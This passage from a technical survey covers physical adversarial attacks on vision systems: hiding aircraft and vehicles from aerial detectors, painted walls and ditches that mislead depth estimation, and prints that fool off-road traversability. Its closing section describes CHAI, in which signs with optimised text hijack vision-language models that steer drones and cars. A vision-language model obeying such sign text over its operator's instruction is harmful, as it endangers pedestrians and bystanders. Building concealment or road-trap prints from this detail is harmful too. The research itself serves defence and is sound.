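Here s_i is the objectness score of the i-th detected aircraft, n is the number of detected aircraft, and TV is the smoothness penalty from the previous section, with a weight α of 1.5. This loss uses the scores of all detected aircraft at each step, whereas the one used by Du and colleagues uses only the highest score in the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced this loss and reported that it made the computation faster and the patterns stronger.

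To train such a sheet, Lian and colleagues pasted all of it, including its pictured aircraft, next to each real aircraft in aerial photographs. The program then lowered the scores of both aircraft. Pasting only the background around the real aircraft had failed because they differed from the mask in shape and viewing angle, so the background covered parts of them.

They computed a separate sheet for each of 20 detectors, printed the sheets on an office laser printer, and placed eighteen 1:400 scale model aircraft on them. The table gives the average confidence over the 18 models for six of the detectors, each attacked with a pattern computed on that same detector. Detections with confidence below 0.2 counted as zero. The patterns on and beside the aircraft come from the group's 2022 method.

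| Detector | No pattern | Pattern on the aircraft | Pattern beside it | Printed background around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

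Ten of the 20 detectors found none of the 18 aircraft on the printed background. A pattern placed beside the aircraft had very little effect, so changing some of the context is not enough. The older patterns had almost no effect even at the same size and position as the new background, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In further photographs from other angles and in other light, the detector still reported none of the protected models above the 0.2 cut-off.

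The backgrounds also worked against detectors they were not computed on, though less consistently than the paper claims. A sheet computed on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model in the test, hid every model aircraft from seven other detectors. Lian and colleagues report an average confidence below 0.208 for each remaining detector, but their full results list 0.391 for YOLOv5m, a larger version of the same detector. A sheet computed on YOLOv2 hid every model aircraft from RepPoints and cut RetinaNet's average confidence from 0.988 to 0.206, but lowered YOLOv3's only from 0.897 to 0.879.

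Lian and colleagues call the transfer from YOLOv2 poor and suggest that such a weak detector has learned too little for a pattern to exploit in stronger ones. The SSD results count against this explanation. SSD is also an old design and was among the easier detectors to attack in the team's digital tests, yet all 20 detectors scored 0.343 or less against the sheet computed on it. The data do not show how an attacker could tell in advance which substitute detector to choose.

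Almost all the evidence for the method comes from tests with model aircraft. In the digital tests, the sheet lay beside real aircraft, as it had in training, and the method had no clear lead. Against YOLOv2, it left 63 percent of the detector's original average precision, while the older pattern, placed on the aircraft, left 6 percent. The method produced strong results only when model aircraft stood on the flat printed sheet.

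A 1:400 model of a 40-metre aircraft is 10 cm long, but a square background for the real aircraft would cover about 1,600 square metres and have seams, folds, tyre marks and wind lifting its edges. Most of the twenty detectors are also older designs. The car pattern that Lou and colleagues computed had far less effect on two larger models than on older ones, and a printed background might be less effective in the same way.

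### Patterns on the object itself

In 2020, Den Hollander and colleagues proposed covering part of an aircraft with an adversarial patch. Du and colleagues point out that the 2020 study tested the idea only by editing images, without printing a patch. The later comparison on scale models suggests that such patches work well against some detectors and hardly at all against others. In the table above, a pattern on the aircraft left YOLOv2 almost unable to detect it but lowered the Swin Transformer's confidence by only 13 percent.

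Covering the whole surface gives the attacker more area. Wang and colleagues note that a texture fitted to an object's shape can also work from many angles, while a flat patch works only from certain ones. On a vehicle, this means a printed wrap over the bodywork, which is expensive to print and hard to fit.

In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory measured how much of a vehicle wrap's effect remains when the wrap is made easier to produce. They computed wraps against three detectors at once in one rendering program, then tested them in a second, more realistic one. Their success rate is the number of vehicles the detector newly missed minus the number it newly found, divided by the number it had originally found.

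| Wrap | Success in the first renderer | Success in the realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Coarse blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Coarse blocks, windows clear, few colours chosen by the optimisation | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Coarse blocks, windows clear, five colours taken from the background | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random coarse blocks in five fixed colours, whole vehicle | 3.2% | 20.2% |

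Using coarse blocks made the wrap only slightly less effective, which helps an attacker because large blocks are easier to cut and apply than a detailed print. Leaving the windows clear so that a driver can see reduced its effectiveness much more. The fifth row is strange because a wrap in the colours of the ground almost failed in the renderer used to compute it but did as well as its rivals in the realistic one. Ordinary camouflage may explain some of that, since random blocks also hid a fifth of the vehicles in the realistic renderer. The difference also means that a success rate from a single renderer is weak evidence of how a wrap would perform in a real car park.

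The team also changed the shape of the vehicle. Deformation without any pattern reached 79 percent in the realistic renderer, more than the best wrap. But the deformation had to be large to work that well, and the team judged such bodywork too expensive to make and too difficult to fit and use.

### Area, movement, people and viewpoints

Of these studies, only Du and colleagues' offers detailed measurements of printed patterns on and around full-size vehicles, and it used three cars. The two studies by Lian's group combine edited aerial images with scale models. Woo and Lee's new results come from edited images, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used only rendered ones. None tested a printed pattern on or around a real aircraft. The choice between putting a pattern on the ground and putting it on the object therefore rests on a few matched measurements and a lot of geometric reasoning.

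A ground pattern needs more material than a roof sheet to achieve the same effect. The three strips around a car had a total area of 1.9 square metres, almost twice that of the roof sheet, but the printed strips still worked less well. Both can be unusable if the camera's resolution is too low. In the aerial photographs that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used, one pixel covers 12.5 cm, so the roof sheet would span about 10 by 7 pixels and a strip would be less than 2 pixels wide. They conclude that such patches are too small for this kind of imagery, which is one reason they covered the whole vehicle. A background as large as an aircraft avoids the problem because it spans as many pixels as the aircraft does.

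Researchers have since tried to make the backgrounds smaller. Woo and Lee describe a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that balances a background's size against its effect. It keeps Pareto-efficient designs, meaning that no other design is smaller and at least as effective, or the same size and more effective.

The biggest weakness of ground patterns is that they protect a vehicle only in its parking place, whereas a wrap or roof sheet also protects it on the road. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used their own judgement to score methods for cost, installation and use. They gave the roof sheet 3 points and the ground strips 0, citing limited mobility. Mobility matters much less for an aircraft that spends most of its time on the same stand, and with a ground sheet the operator doesn't have to stick anything to the aircraft's skin. But the sheet stays visible after the aircraft leaves, so a human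 analyst can use it to work out where to look next time.

A person can spot most of these patterns at once, so an aircraft in the middle of a brightly coloured square is easier for an analyst to notice than one on plain concrete, even if the detector misses it. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, tried to deceive both the analyst and the detector. They start with an image in the colours of the surroundings, add small changes, and pass the result through Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. A written prompt describing the surroundings keeps the colours close to theirs. They then use the detector's scores to guide the changes, which end up mostly in the texture.

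In digital tests, these patches came within two percentage points of an unrestricted pattern in mean average precision, and Kong and colleagues report that they outperformed it in certain physical scenes. Shrestha and colleagues found a far greater loss of effectiveness when they made a decal resemble a cargo design. The difference may come from the freedom Kong and colleagues left in the texture, though the models and measures also differ. To show that the patches look natural, Kong and colleagues offer visual comparisons and the difference in colour from the surroundings. A close colour match makes a patch less conspicuous, but an analyst may still notice its hard rectangular edge.

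The patches were designed for car roofs, but the idea seems to suit a ground sheet even better, because the sheet can match the soil around it and has no bodywork to reveal it. A pattern in muted colours would still have to disrupt the detector enough to hide the object, and the weak result from the strips around the white car suggests that even bright colours don't always do that.

The number of viewpoints matters for every flat print. Sheets on the ground and on a roof both look compressed from the side, but the object can also block part of the ground sheet. Blocking affects a complete background less than a narrow strip because plenty of the background remains visible on the near side. Of these methods, only a wrap has a pattern that is still visible to a camera near the ground.

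Defence research has mostly focused on patterns printed on car roofs. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains aerial detectors to resist attacks, uses Du and colleagues' set-up of a fixed camera above a street and lets the attacker print only on a car's roof. A detector that passes this test may still depend heavily on the ground around the car.

### False targets and solid decoys

An attacker can use the same loop to make a detector report an object on empty ground. The simplest loss for this purpose is the negative of the score that the hiding attacks try to lower:

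L = −s

To create a false target, the optimisation raises the detector's confidence at the chosen place. YOLOv3 considers 4,032 candidate boxes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A false target needs only one box above the threshold, so in this respect it is easier than hiding a car, which requires keeping every box that fits the car below the threshold. But the attacker usually wants a particular label such as "aircraft", and Wang and colleagues describe attacks that aim for a chosen label as more difficult than attacks that accept any error.

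A picture of an aircraft, which is a lookalike scene, avoids this difficulty and may also convince a person. An optimised pattern that a detector labels as an aircraft might look like coloured noise to a person, and an analyst who checks the image would dismiss it. Enough of these patterns could still waste the analyst's time.

The studies above all aimed to hide objects, but the work of Lian and colleagues contains evidence that printed images can also make detectors report objects that aren't there. Their training method relied on the detector finding both the model aircraft pictured in each pasted sheet and the real aircraft next to it. The 20 detectors also gave the solid 1:400 models average confidences between 0.71 and 0.999 without any printed background, although they had been trained on aerial photographs. The detectors identified both flat pictures and small replicas as aircraft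 because a single image gave them no measure of absolute size.

This does not show how often a full-size print on the ground would pass as a real aircraft. A detector that uses context might also be less confident in a printed aircraft in a meadow than in one on an apron, so the attacker may have to choose or print suitable surroundings.

From directly overhead, a flat print and a solid decoy can have the same outline and colours on camera, but they look increasingly different as the camera moves to the side. At 45 degrees from vertical, a vehicle 2.5 m high shows a side wall that hides 2.5 m of the ground behind it. A flat print has no side wall, and its apparent length in the direction of view shrinks to 71 percent. A side wall printed on the sheet looks right from only one direction.

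Shadows cause a similar problem. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the same vehicle casts a shadow 4.3 m long. A printed shadow can match this at one time of day, but the sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour on average. A solid decoy casts a correct shadow all day without any design work, and its roof shifts against the ground like a real vehicle's as a drone flies past.

The dummy tanks of the Second World War had these advantages, but crews had to build or inflate them and carry them into place. Prints roll up, so one lorry could carry many. A print may be enough to fool a satellite that takes a single, nearly vertical image, where depth is hard to judge and shadows are the main clue. A drone that circles the site for several minutes captures it from every side, which makes a flat picture of an aircraft much harder to pass off as a real one.

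## Painted depth: false roads, holes and open space

Many vehicles, unlike a circling drone, estimate depth from one image at a time, so a painted scene can mislead them. A road painted on a wall looks like open space, and a ditch painted on a solid road looks like a drop.

### Depth cues in a single image

On open ground, a model can judge distance from height in the image, because flat ground appears lower in the picture the closer it is to the camera. For a level camera at height H with a focal length of f pixels, flat ground at distance Z lies this many pixels below the horizon:

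y = fH/Z

With a camera height of H = 1.5 m and a focal length of f = 1,000 pixels, ground 10 m away appears 150 pixels below the horizon, ground 20 m away 75 pixels below, and ground 40 m away 37.5 pixels below. The same rule gives the distance to a car or tree, using the image row where it touches the ground.

Models use texture, familiar sizes, overlap and perspective to estimate depth, according to *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025). *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds outlines, shading, highlights and the way objects meet the ground to this list. Converging painted lane edges suggest a road running into the distance, and a dark band painted under a bright edge suggests the shaded side of a ditch.

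A painted wall can also reproduce the height cue. If a wall stands 20 m from the camera in the example above, its foot appears 75 pixels below the horizon, just as flat ground at 20 m would. A point painted 75 cm up the wall appears only 37.5 pixels below the horizon, at the same height in the image as flat road 40 m away. A point 1.2 m up appears at the same height as road 100 m away. The painter can therefore fit the whole road, from the wall to the horizon, into the lowest 1.5 m of the wall.

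The picture is exact from only one viewpoint, but it still looks like a road as the car approaches. When the car is 10 m from the wall, the point painted 75 cm up has moved to the image row where flat road 20 m away would appear. The painted road also keeps its apparent width, as long as the camera stays in line with the painting and at the height the painter assumed. Only the change between images is wrong, because the car has driven 10 m while the painted point appears to have come 20 m closer. A depth model that processes each frame separately cannot detect this mismatch.

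A ditch painted on the ground is harder to make convincing. The painted sheet lies flat, so it appears at the same height in the image as flat ground at that distance, which conflicts with the depth suggested by the painted shading and edges. Researchers who attack depth models have focused on cars and other obstacles, and little is known about how a model would weigh these cues for a painted ditch.

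Some evidence suggests that an object's estimated depth depends heavily on its surroundings. Zheng, Hu and colleagues used gradients in *π-Jack* (2024) to measure how strongly each pixel affected the depth that the model Monodepth2 estimated for one object. For a road sign, the most influential pixels were on the pavement and in a distant line of trees. For a car, they were on the road and on a building beside it. These are only two example scenes and one model, but they suggest that a print can change the estimated distance of an object it does not touch.

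### Printed patches on vehicles

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) apparently describes the first attack on single-image depth estimation in real scenes. Its printed patches were easy for a person to notice and were designed to disturb the depth map only around themselves. The paper attributes their success to the models' heavy reliance on cues other than depth itself.

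Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, wanted a small patch on the back of a car to make the whole car look further away. Their loss was in essence:

L = E[ Σ over the car's pixels of (1/D)² ]

D is the model's estimated distance for a pixel, and E averages over scenes and viewing conditions. The loss falls as the estimated distances rise. The program also moved and shrank the patch until it covered one-ninth of the car's rear, and another penalty made the pattern resemble dirt or rust.

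In computer tests, the car was 7 m from the camera, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The patch changed the car's estimated distance by an average of 16.8 m on Monodepth2, 15.2 m on DepthHints and 6.3 m on Manydepth. Manydepth is the only one of the three designed to use neighbouring video frames as well, but the test does not show whether this explains its smaller error.

Much of the effect came from including the whole car in the loss. With the patch in the best of nine fixed positions, a loss that covered only the patch produced an error of 8.5 m on Monodepth2. Extending the loss to the whole car raised the error to 15.0 m, and letting the program choose the position as well raised it to 16.8 m.

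Cheng and colleagues then tested a printed patch on a real car along three driving routes. Over about 1,300 video frames in each condition, the average depth error was 7.8 m with the patch and 0.6 m without it. An object detector found the car in 5 percent of the frames with the patch and 91 percent without it.

The detection result applies to systems that search for vehicles in a point cloud made from a depth map. The detector Cheng and colleagues used had no access to the photograph. A detector working directly from the image might still have found the car, because eight-ninths of its rear was unaltered.

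Because a flat patch works only from certain angles, *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used a texture fitted to the vehicle's surface. Printed versions on model vehicles caused depth errors of more than 10 m.

### Ordinary objects and road markings

Zheng and colleagues used ordinary solid objects, such as poles, flags, ladders and clumps of grass, rather than computed patterns. They looked for positions where one of these objects would change the estimated depth of something else in the scene. Their program needed only the model's output. It tried a group of candidate positions, moved them towards the best ones found so far, and averaged each result over 25 images with slightly different viewpoints and lighting.

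They inserted the objects into real driving photographs from KITTI, a public dataset widely used in depth research, and the average depth error was 14.75 m. The median error was 19.7 m when the target was a tree, 11.2 m for vehicles and 10.2 m for traffic signs. In one example, a clump of grass made a distant bush look much closer, although the two did not touch in the image. Size mattered less than shape and texture, with thin poles causing a median error of 21.1 m, compared with 10.2 m for bulky rubbish bins.

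The change in estimated depth stayed at around 20 m when the inserted object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but could fall to 3 m when the object was 40 m away. The search maximised the change in depth regardless of direction, so an attacker could not tell in advance whether the target would look nearer or further away.

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "far attack", which increases an obstacle's estimated distance and can make a vehicle brake too late, from a "near attack", which decreases it and can make the vehicle brake for no reason. In a driving simulation, Zheng and colleagues' method led to sudden braking, faulty lane changes and collisions.

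These objects were solid, so they had real depth. A printed picture of grass could provide a similar texture, but the experiments do not show that it would work as well.

AdvRM, an attack presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, is closer to a printed ground sheet. Its adversarial patch lies on the road, disguised as a road marking, and changes the estimated depth of an obstacle that the attacker has not altered. According to He and colleagues, this happens because the models rely heavily on the road surface. The height cue is a plausible explanation. If a model estimates a car's distance from the road around its wheels, a misleading pattern there can change that estimate. A pattern on the road is also useful to an attacker because one print could affect the estimated distance of whatever stops near it.

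Newer depth models can also be fooled. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked the small version of Depth Anything V2, the model family that Marsal and colleagues used on their robot. They projected computed patterns of light onto a locker in a 1:12 scale model of a room. The model then estimated that the locker, except at its edges, was as far away as the wall behind it. The locker scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 (vanished from the depth map) to 1 (fully present).

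Finding a pattern took as many as 54,400 projections for one object in one scene. In each of up to 1,700 rounds, the program projected 32 candidates, photographed the results, ran the depth model and adjusted the pattern. In a separate test on an older model, a pattern computed in simulation worked far less well in the real room. The projected light was also plainly visible. The experiment shows that a recent model can still make this kind of error, but it provides little evidence of how easily an outdoor print could cause it.

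### Repeated texture and two-camera depth

A stereo system avoids many of these problems by measuring depth from two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in the left and right images and measures the disparity, which is the horizontal shift between the two positions. For cameras a distance B apart, the point's distance is:

Z = fB/d

where d is the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, a point 10 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels. The painted shading of a flat sheet does not change this measurement, provided that the program matches the right points.

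Repeated texture makes the right match hard to find. Suppose a sheet 10 m away has a pattern that repeats every 20 cm, or every 20 pixels in the image. A patch of the pattern in the left image then matches the right image equally well at disparities of 10, 30 and 50 pixels. Those correspond to distances of 30 m, 10 m and 6 m. In general, if C(x, d) is the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then:

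C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n. The program has several equally good answers and must use other information to choose between them.

That other information is often enough to estimate distance accurately. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) digitally inserted a patch of plain repeated texture at 7 m, and the RAFT-Stereo network estimated its distance as 7.1 m. The patch's edges probably helped, because they still had only one good match in the other camera's image. When the team left regular gaps between the repeated tiles, the estimate rose to as much as 14.1 m.

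Xing and colleagues then optimised the tiles and gaps together, aiming for a disparity of zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance. In computer tests, they counted the attack as successful at a pixel only if the disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels and the estimated distance was several times too large. The attack succeeded at 55 percent of the patches' pixels on the network PSMNet, 92 percent on STTR and 97 percent on DeepPruner.

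The printed versions had a weaker effect. To imitate a stereo pair, the team took two photographs with one phone from positions 30 cm apart, and they attribute part of the loss to this imprecise method and to changes in light. The prints also disrupted an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, from several angles, but the team shows this only in depth images and gives no error figures. They describe their patch as the first to work on learned stereo models both digitally and in print. Another group had already placed a printed patch in a real scene in 2024, but only for static images.

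In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) first tested patterns optimised pixel by pixel and found that they rarely transferred from one model to another. They computed patches on each of nine stereo models and tested them on the other eight, which gave 72 pairs. In 85 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on which stage of the matching process they attacked, less than a tenth of the patch's pixels had errors.

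They therefore built PatchHunter, which searches among about 44,000 combinations of simple visual features, such as shape, colour and texture. A reinforcement learning program used only the models' outputs to learn which combinations caused the largest errors. The successful patterns mostly combined repeated blocks, sharp edges and regular cut-outs. Repetition creates several possible matches, while the cut-outs break the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually have similar depths. These patterns transferred far better, causing errors in more than half of the patch's pixels for 60 percent of the pairs.

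Liu and colleagues also tested prints in front of a real ground vehicle with cameras 30 cm apart. They had strengthened the pixel-optimised print by repeating it in blocks. The vehicle approached from 10 m to 2 m away while two recent stereo models processed its images. The table gives the share of the print's pixels with a disparity error above both 3 pixels and 5 percent.

| Distance to the print | PatchHunter print | Pixel-optimised print |
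|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The attack was strongest when the vehicle was close, which is when there is the least time to correct a mistake. It still worked in shade and in direct noon sunlight, though the share of wrong pixels fell from 70 percent in ordinary daylight to between 41 and 43 percent.

The vehicle carried no lidar to measure the true distances, so the team filled the print's area in the recorded images with a plain, distinctive colour, ran the same stereo models again and treated those results as correct. The table therefore shows how often the pattern disturbed the match, but not whether a vehicle would have driven into the print. The prints in both studies faced the cameras, so the results do not show how well a repeated pattern would work on a sheet flat on the ground.

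PatchHunter's patterns also distorted the depth maps of three conventional stereo programs that do not use neural networks. The weakness therefore lies partly in the method of matching two images, so replacing the network with older software would not be enough to remove it.

### Mark Rober's painted wall

Mark Rober tested complete cars rather than a depth model alone. Besides the painted wall test, his video showed the Tesla hitting a child-sized dummy in simulated fog and heavy rain, according to press reports collected by the OECD. Poor visibility caused those failures, whereas the wall tested the car's response to a false picture in clear air.

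Some viewers called the video a hoax, and others questioned whether the test was fair. Some of Tesla's defenders disputed the result because the footage showed that Autopilot, which had been steering the car, switched itself off less than a second before the impact. But at 40 miles per hour a car covers about 18 m in a second and needs about 20 m to stop even under hard braking, so the car could no longer have stopped before the wall when Autopilot switched off. The press reports also describe a US safety investigation that found Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact in several real crashes.

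A stronger objection is that the Lexus had different braking software as well as lidar, so its success cannot be credited to the sensor alone. The painting's part in the crash is also uncertain. Several runs at the same wall, with and without the painted road, would show whether the Tesla hit it because of the picture or would have hit any unfamiliar wall.

The result fits what is known about depth estimation from a single image, and Cheng and colleagues report that Tesla uses a model of this kind in Autopilot. But nobody outside Tesla can tell from the video which part of the system failed. A single crash also cannot establish a failure rate or show how later cameras or software would respond.

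### When parallax exposes a flat print

A system that compares two viewpoints can check whether painted depth is real. Take a camera 1.5 m above the ground and a printed sheet 20 m away that shows a ditch 0.5 m deep. The line of sight to the sheet drops 1.5 m over 20 m. In a real ditch it would continue to the floor, 2 m below the camera, and by similar triangles it would get there at:

20 × 2/1.5 = 26.7 m

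With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, the sheet has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3/20 = 15 pixels. The floor of a real ditch would have a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3/26.7 = 11.25 pixels. The 3.75-pixel difference reveals the print if the program matches the two images correctly.

With cameras only 5 cm apart, the disparities are 2.5 and about 1.9 pixels. A good program may still detect the 0.6-pixel difference on sharp texture, but blur or a slight misalignment of the cameras can hide it. Turning one camera by 0.06 degrees relative to the other shifts its image by about a pixel.

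Suppose a drone looks straight down from 100 m at a flat sheet with a picture of a ditch 1 m deep. The floor of a real ditch would be 101 m away. With cameras 10 cm apart, the disparity is 1 pixel for the sheet and 0.99 pixels for the real floor. If the drone instead flies 20 m and compares the images from both ends of that path, the disparities are 200 and 198 pixels.

| Viewpoints | Shift of the print | Shift of a real ditch floor | Difference |
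|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, cameras 30 cm apart | 15 pixels | 11.25 pixels | 3.75 pixels |
| Ground vehicle, cameras 5 cm apart | 2.5 pixels | 1.9 pixels | 0.6 pixel |
| Drone at 100 m, cameras 10 cm apart | 1 pixel | 0.99 pixel | 0.01 pixel |
| Drone at 100 m, images 20 m apart | 200 pixels | 198 pixels | 2 pixels |

A small stereo camera would therefore be almost useless for detecting the print from a hovering drone, but a drone that flies past has a reasonable chance of detecting it. The drone has to measure how far it has moved and correct for any tilt. Comparing the sheet with the surrounding ground helps, because a flat print shifts by the same amount as that ground in the drone's images, while the floor of a real ditch shifts less.

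The ground-vehicle example assumes a wide ditch. A line of sight that passes just over the near edge at 20 m needs another 6.7 m to reach the floor. If the ditch is only 1 m wide, the line hits the far side first, at 21 m and just 7.5 cm below ground level. At 20 m, even with cameras 30 cm apart, a print of this narrow ditch differs from a real one by no more than 0.7 pixel. The difference grows to 2.7 pixels at 10 m and 10 pixels at 5 m. A vehicle could slow down and check again, but if it were still moving at 5 metres per second when it was 5 m away, it would have only one second left.

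Driving forwards also gives a single camera a second viewpoint. In the wide-ditch example, the print and the floor of a real ditch both start 75 pixels below the horizon. After the vehicle has driven 5 m, the print is 100 pixels below the horizon, but the real floor would be only 92. The images contain this evidence, though the software may not use it. The same comparison would expose a painted wall, because scenery painted to look distant would approach too quickly.

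A flat picture of depth can fool software that analyzes each image separately, or software that compares images taken from viewpoints that are close together relative to their distance from the picture. A shallow or narrow painted ditch is harder to detect than a deep, wide one. Blank or repeated texture also makes the picture harder to detect, because the software has to match two images to measure the shift between them.

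The printed sheet over a real trench needs none of these conditions. It is as flat as the ground it shows, so parallax cannot expose it the way it can expose a painted ditch.

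## Fooling navigation: passable ground, landing sites and position

Even with a correct depth map, the software has to decide from a distance whether a surface will carry the vehicle. A drone picking a landing site has a similar problem. Any machine that works out its position from camera images depends on scenery that an opponent can alter.

### How a vehicle judges ground

Traversability depends on the shape of the ground and on physical properties such as stiffness and friction (Frey, Patel and colleagues, *RoadRunner*, 2024). Cameras and lidars can measure shape from a distance, but not stiffness or friction. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) groups existing methods by the evidence they use: measured shape, appearance, or the vehicle's response on ground it has already crossed.

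A method based on shape computes slope and roughness from measured points, often from lidar. It can reject passable ground, because tall grass may get a similar score to rocks. Frey and colleagues note that such methods generalise well only while their assumptions hold, for example that the ground is rigid. A tarpaulin over a trench is flat but not rigid, so the method could wrongly accept it as passable. If the shape comes from lidar, a blank tarpaulin would deceive the system just as well as one with a picture on it.

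An appearance-based method scores each type of surface, as on the bicycle robot described earlier. It lets a vehicle drive through tall grass that a shape-based method would avoid, but a picture of grass can fool it.

The third kind of method learns from driving. One system records traction, the speed the vehicle achieved divided by the speed its controller commanded. Jia and colleagues record bumpiness, which is in essence:

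b = σ( RMS(a_z) / v )

Here a_z is the vehicle's vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second, RMS is its root-mean-square size, v is the speed, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A neural network learns to predict b from camera images and lidar points, so that the vehicle can assess ground before driving over it. A print can change this prediction, which still depends on how the ground looks, but it can't change the ground the wheels roll over.

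The table shows what a taut printed sheet could do in each case. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because the papers on those methods aimed to improve driving, not to test it against an opponent.

| Method | Sheet over a trench | Sheet over mud | Sheet over firm soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured shape | Hides the hole | Hides ruts, but smooth mud already measures as flat | Cannot create a real slope, step or hole |
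| Appearance | Can make the place look like grass | Can make the place look like grass | Can make the place look like mud or water |
| Predicted response | Can suggest a smooth ride until the vehicle falls | Can suggest good grip until the wheels slip | Can suggest a soft or rough ride |

Learning from driving helps most on mud, because a vehicle whose wheels start to slip may still be able to reverse and then treat similar-looking ground with more caution. At a trench, the vehicle takes its first measurement too late to avoid the drop. A false warning on firm soil could last longest, because the vehicle drives around the sheet and never collects the measurement that would correct the prediction. Jia and colleagues point out that these measurements exist only along paths the vehicle has already driven.

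Predicted bumpiness also affects speed. Jia and colleagues' planner weighs travel time against bumps, which gives a preferred speed of:

v = √( w_time / (w_bump · b^α) )

The two weights w set how heavily time and bumps count. With α = 3, Jia and colleagues' example value, lowering the predicted bumpiness from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the preferred speed by 84 percent, within the vehicle's limits. A sheet that looks like smooth ground could therefore make the vehicle reach the trench faster, leaving less time for any other sensor to trigger a stop.

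Newer systems combine shape with appearance, but this doesn't necessarily let the measured shape overrule the picture. Hoefs, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-VTP*, train a network on scores of this form:

y = y_class · m(slope, roughness)

The class score y_class is 1.00 for paving and similar surfaces, 0.90 for compacted ground, 0.70 for vegetation and 0 for anything that blocks the way. The factor m is 1 on fairly level, smooth ground and falls with slope and roughness to a minimum of 0.12. A flat sheet mistaken for paving would score 1.00 even over a trench. Because m never exceeds 1, shape can lower a score but not raise it, so a flat print mistaken for an obstacle would score 0 even on good soil. These scores are used in training, and the finished network may respond differently to a print. Hoefs and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out slip, sinkage and compliance (how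 far the ground gives under load), which a vehicle can learn about only by driving.

### Stickers and patterns on roads

Physical road tests have also examined whether a few marks on the ground can redirect a vehicle. In 2019, the Keen Security Lab at the Chinese company Tencent used stickers to lead a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. According to C4ISRNET, the researchers first triggered the automatic wipers of a Model S, which rely on a camera and a neural network to detect rain, by showing images on a television in a garage. They then turned to steering. Because the car recognised lanes well, they looked for inconspicuous marks that it would detect as a lane instead of trying to hide a real one.

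The test appears to have taken place on a closed course, and C4ISRNET gives no success rate. A lane detector that picks up faint marks is useful where paint has worn away, but the same sensitivity may make it follow stickers that a human driver would ignore.

Later researchers also used the road surface. Sato and colleagues (2021) designed "dirty road" patterns to mislead software that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The road marking in the AdvRM study changed the estimated depth of an obstacle.

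None of this shows that a sheet would draw a vehicle into a trench. Tencent's stickers made the car follow the wrong line, but the road under them could carry it. Vehicles driving off-road usually have no painted lines to follow, so the result matters more for military convoys on roads. C4ISRNET describes a hypothetical case in which stickers divert a convoy's lead vehicle and all the others follow it.

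### Landing sites and written commands

A drone looking for a flat, clear landing area can misjudge a printed sheet in the same ways a ground vehicle can. Some newer designs have another weakness because they let a vision-language model, which takes in images and written instructions and answers in text, choose the landing site. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with human-readable signs.

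In these systems, one part of the model encodes the camera image and another encodes the operator's instructions. A language model combines the two and writes an answer, such as which roof to land on. It therefore processes words on a sign together with the operator's words. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* explains that language models cannot clearly distinguish their developers' instructions from malicious input. An ordinary object detector may mislabel a sign, but it takes no written instructions that it could confuse with the sign's text.

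Burbano and colleagues looked for one sign that would work in many images of a scene:

max over π of Σ 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]

In this formula, π is the wording and colours of the sign, g inserts it into image I_i, p is the instruction given to the model f, and y_i is the answer the attacker wants. The square bracket equals 1 for each success. The attack is black-box because it uses only the model's answers, though the attacker is assumed to know p. A second language model proposed short phrases and was told which ones had worked. A search program then tried combinations of phrases and colours, concentrating on those that succeeded most often.

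The team tested three tasks on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. In the landing task, a drone over a simulated city had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a simulated drone had to find a car from a particular police department, and the attacker labelled a civilian car "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". The driving task used real photographs from a public dataset, and the attacker wanted the car to make an unsafe move, such as driving onto a crossing with pedestrians on it. The team digitally inserted the signs into images it had not used to design them. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim.

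| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
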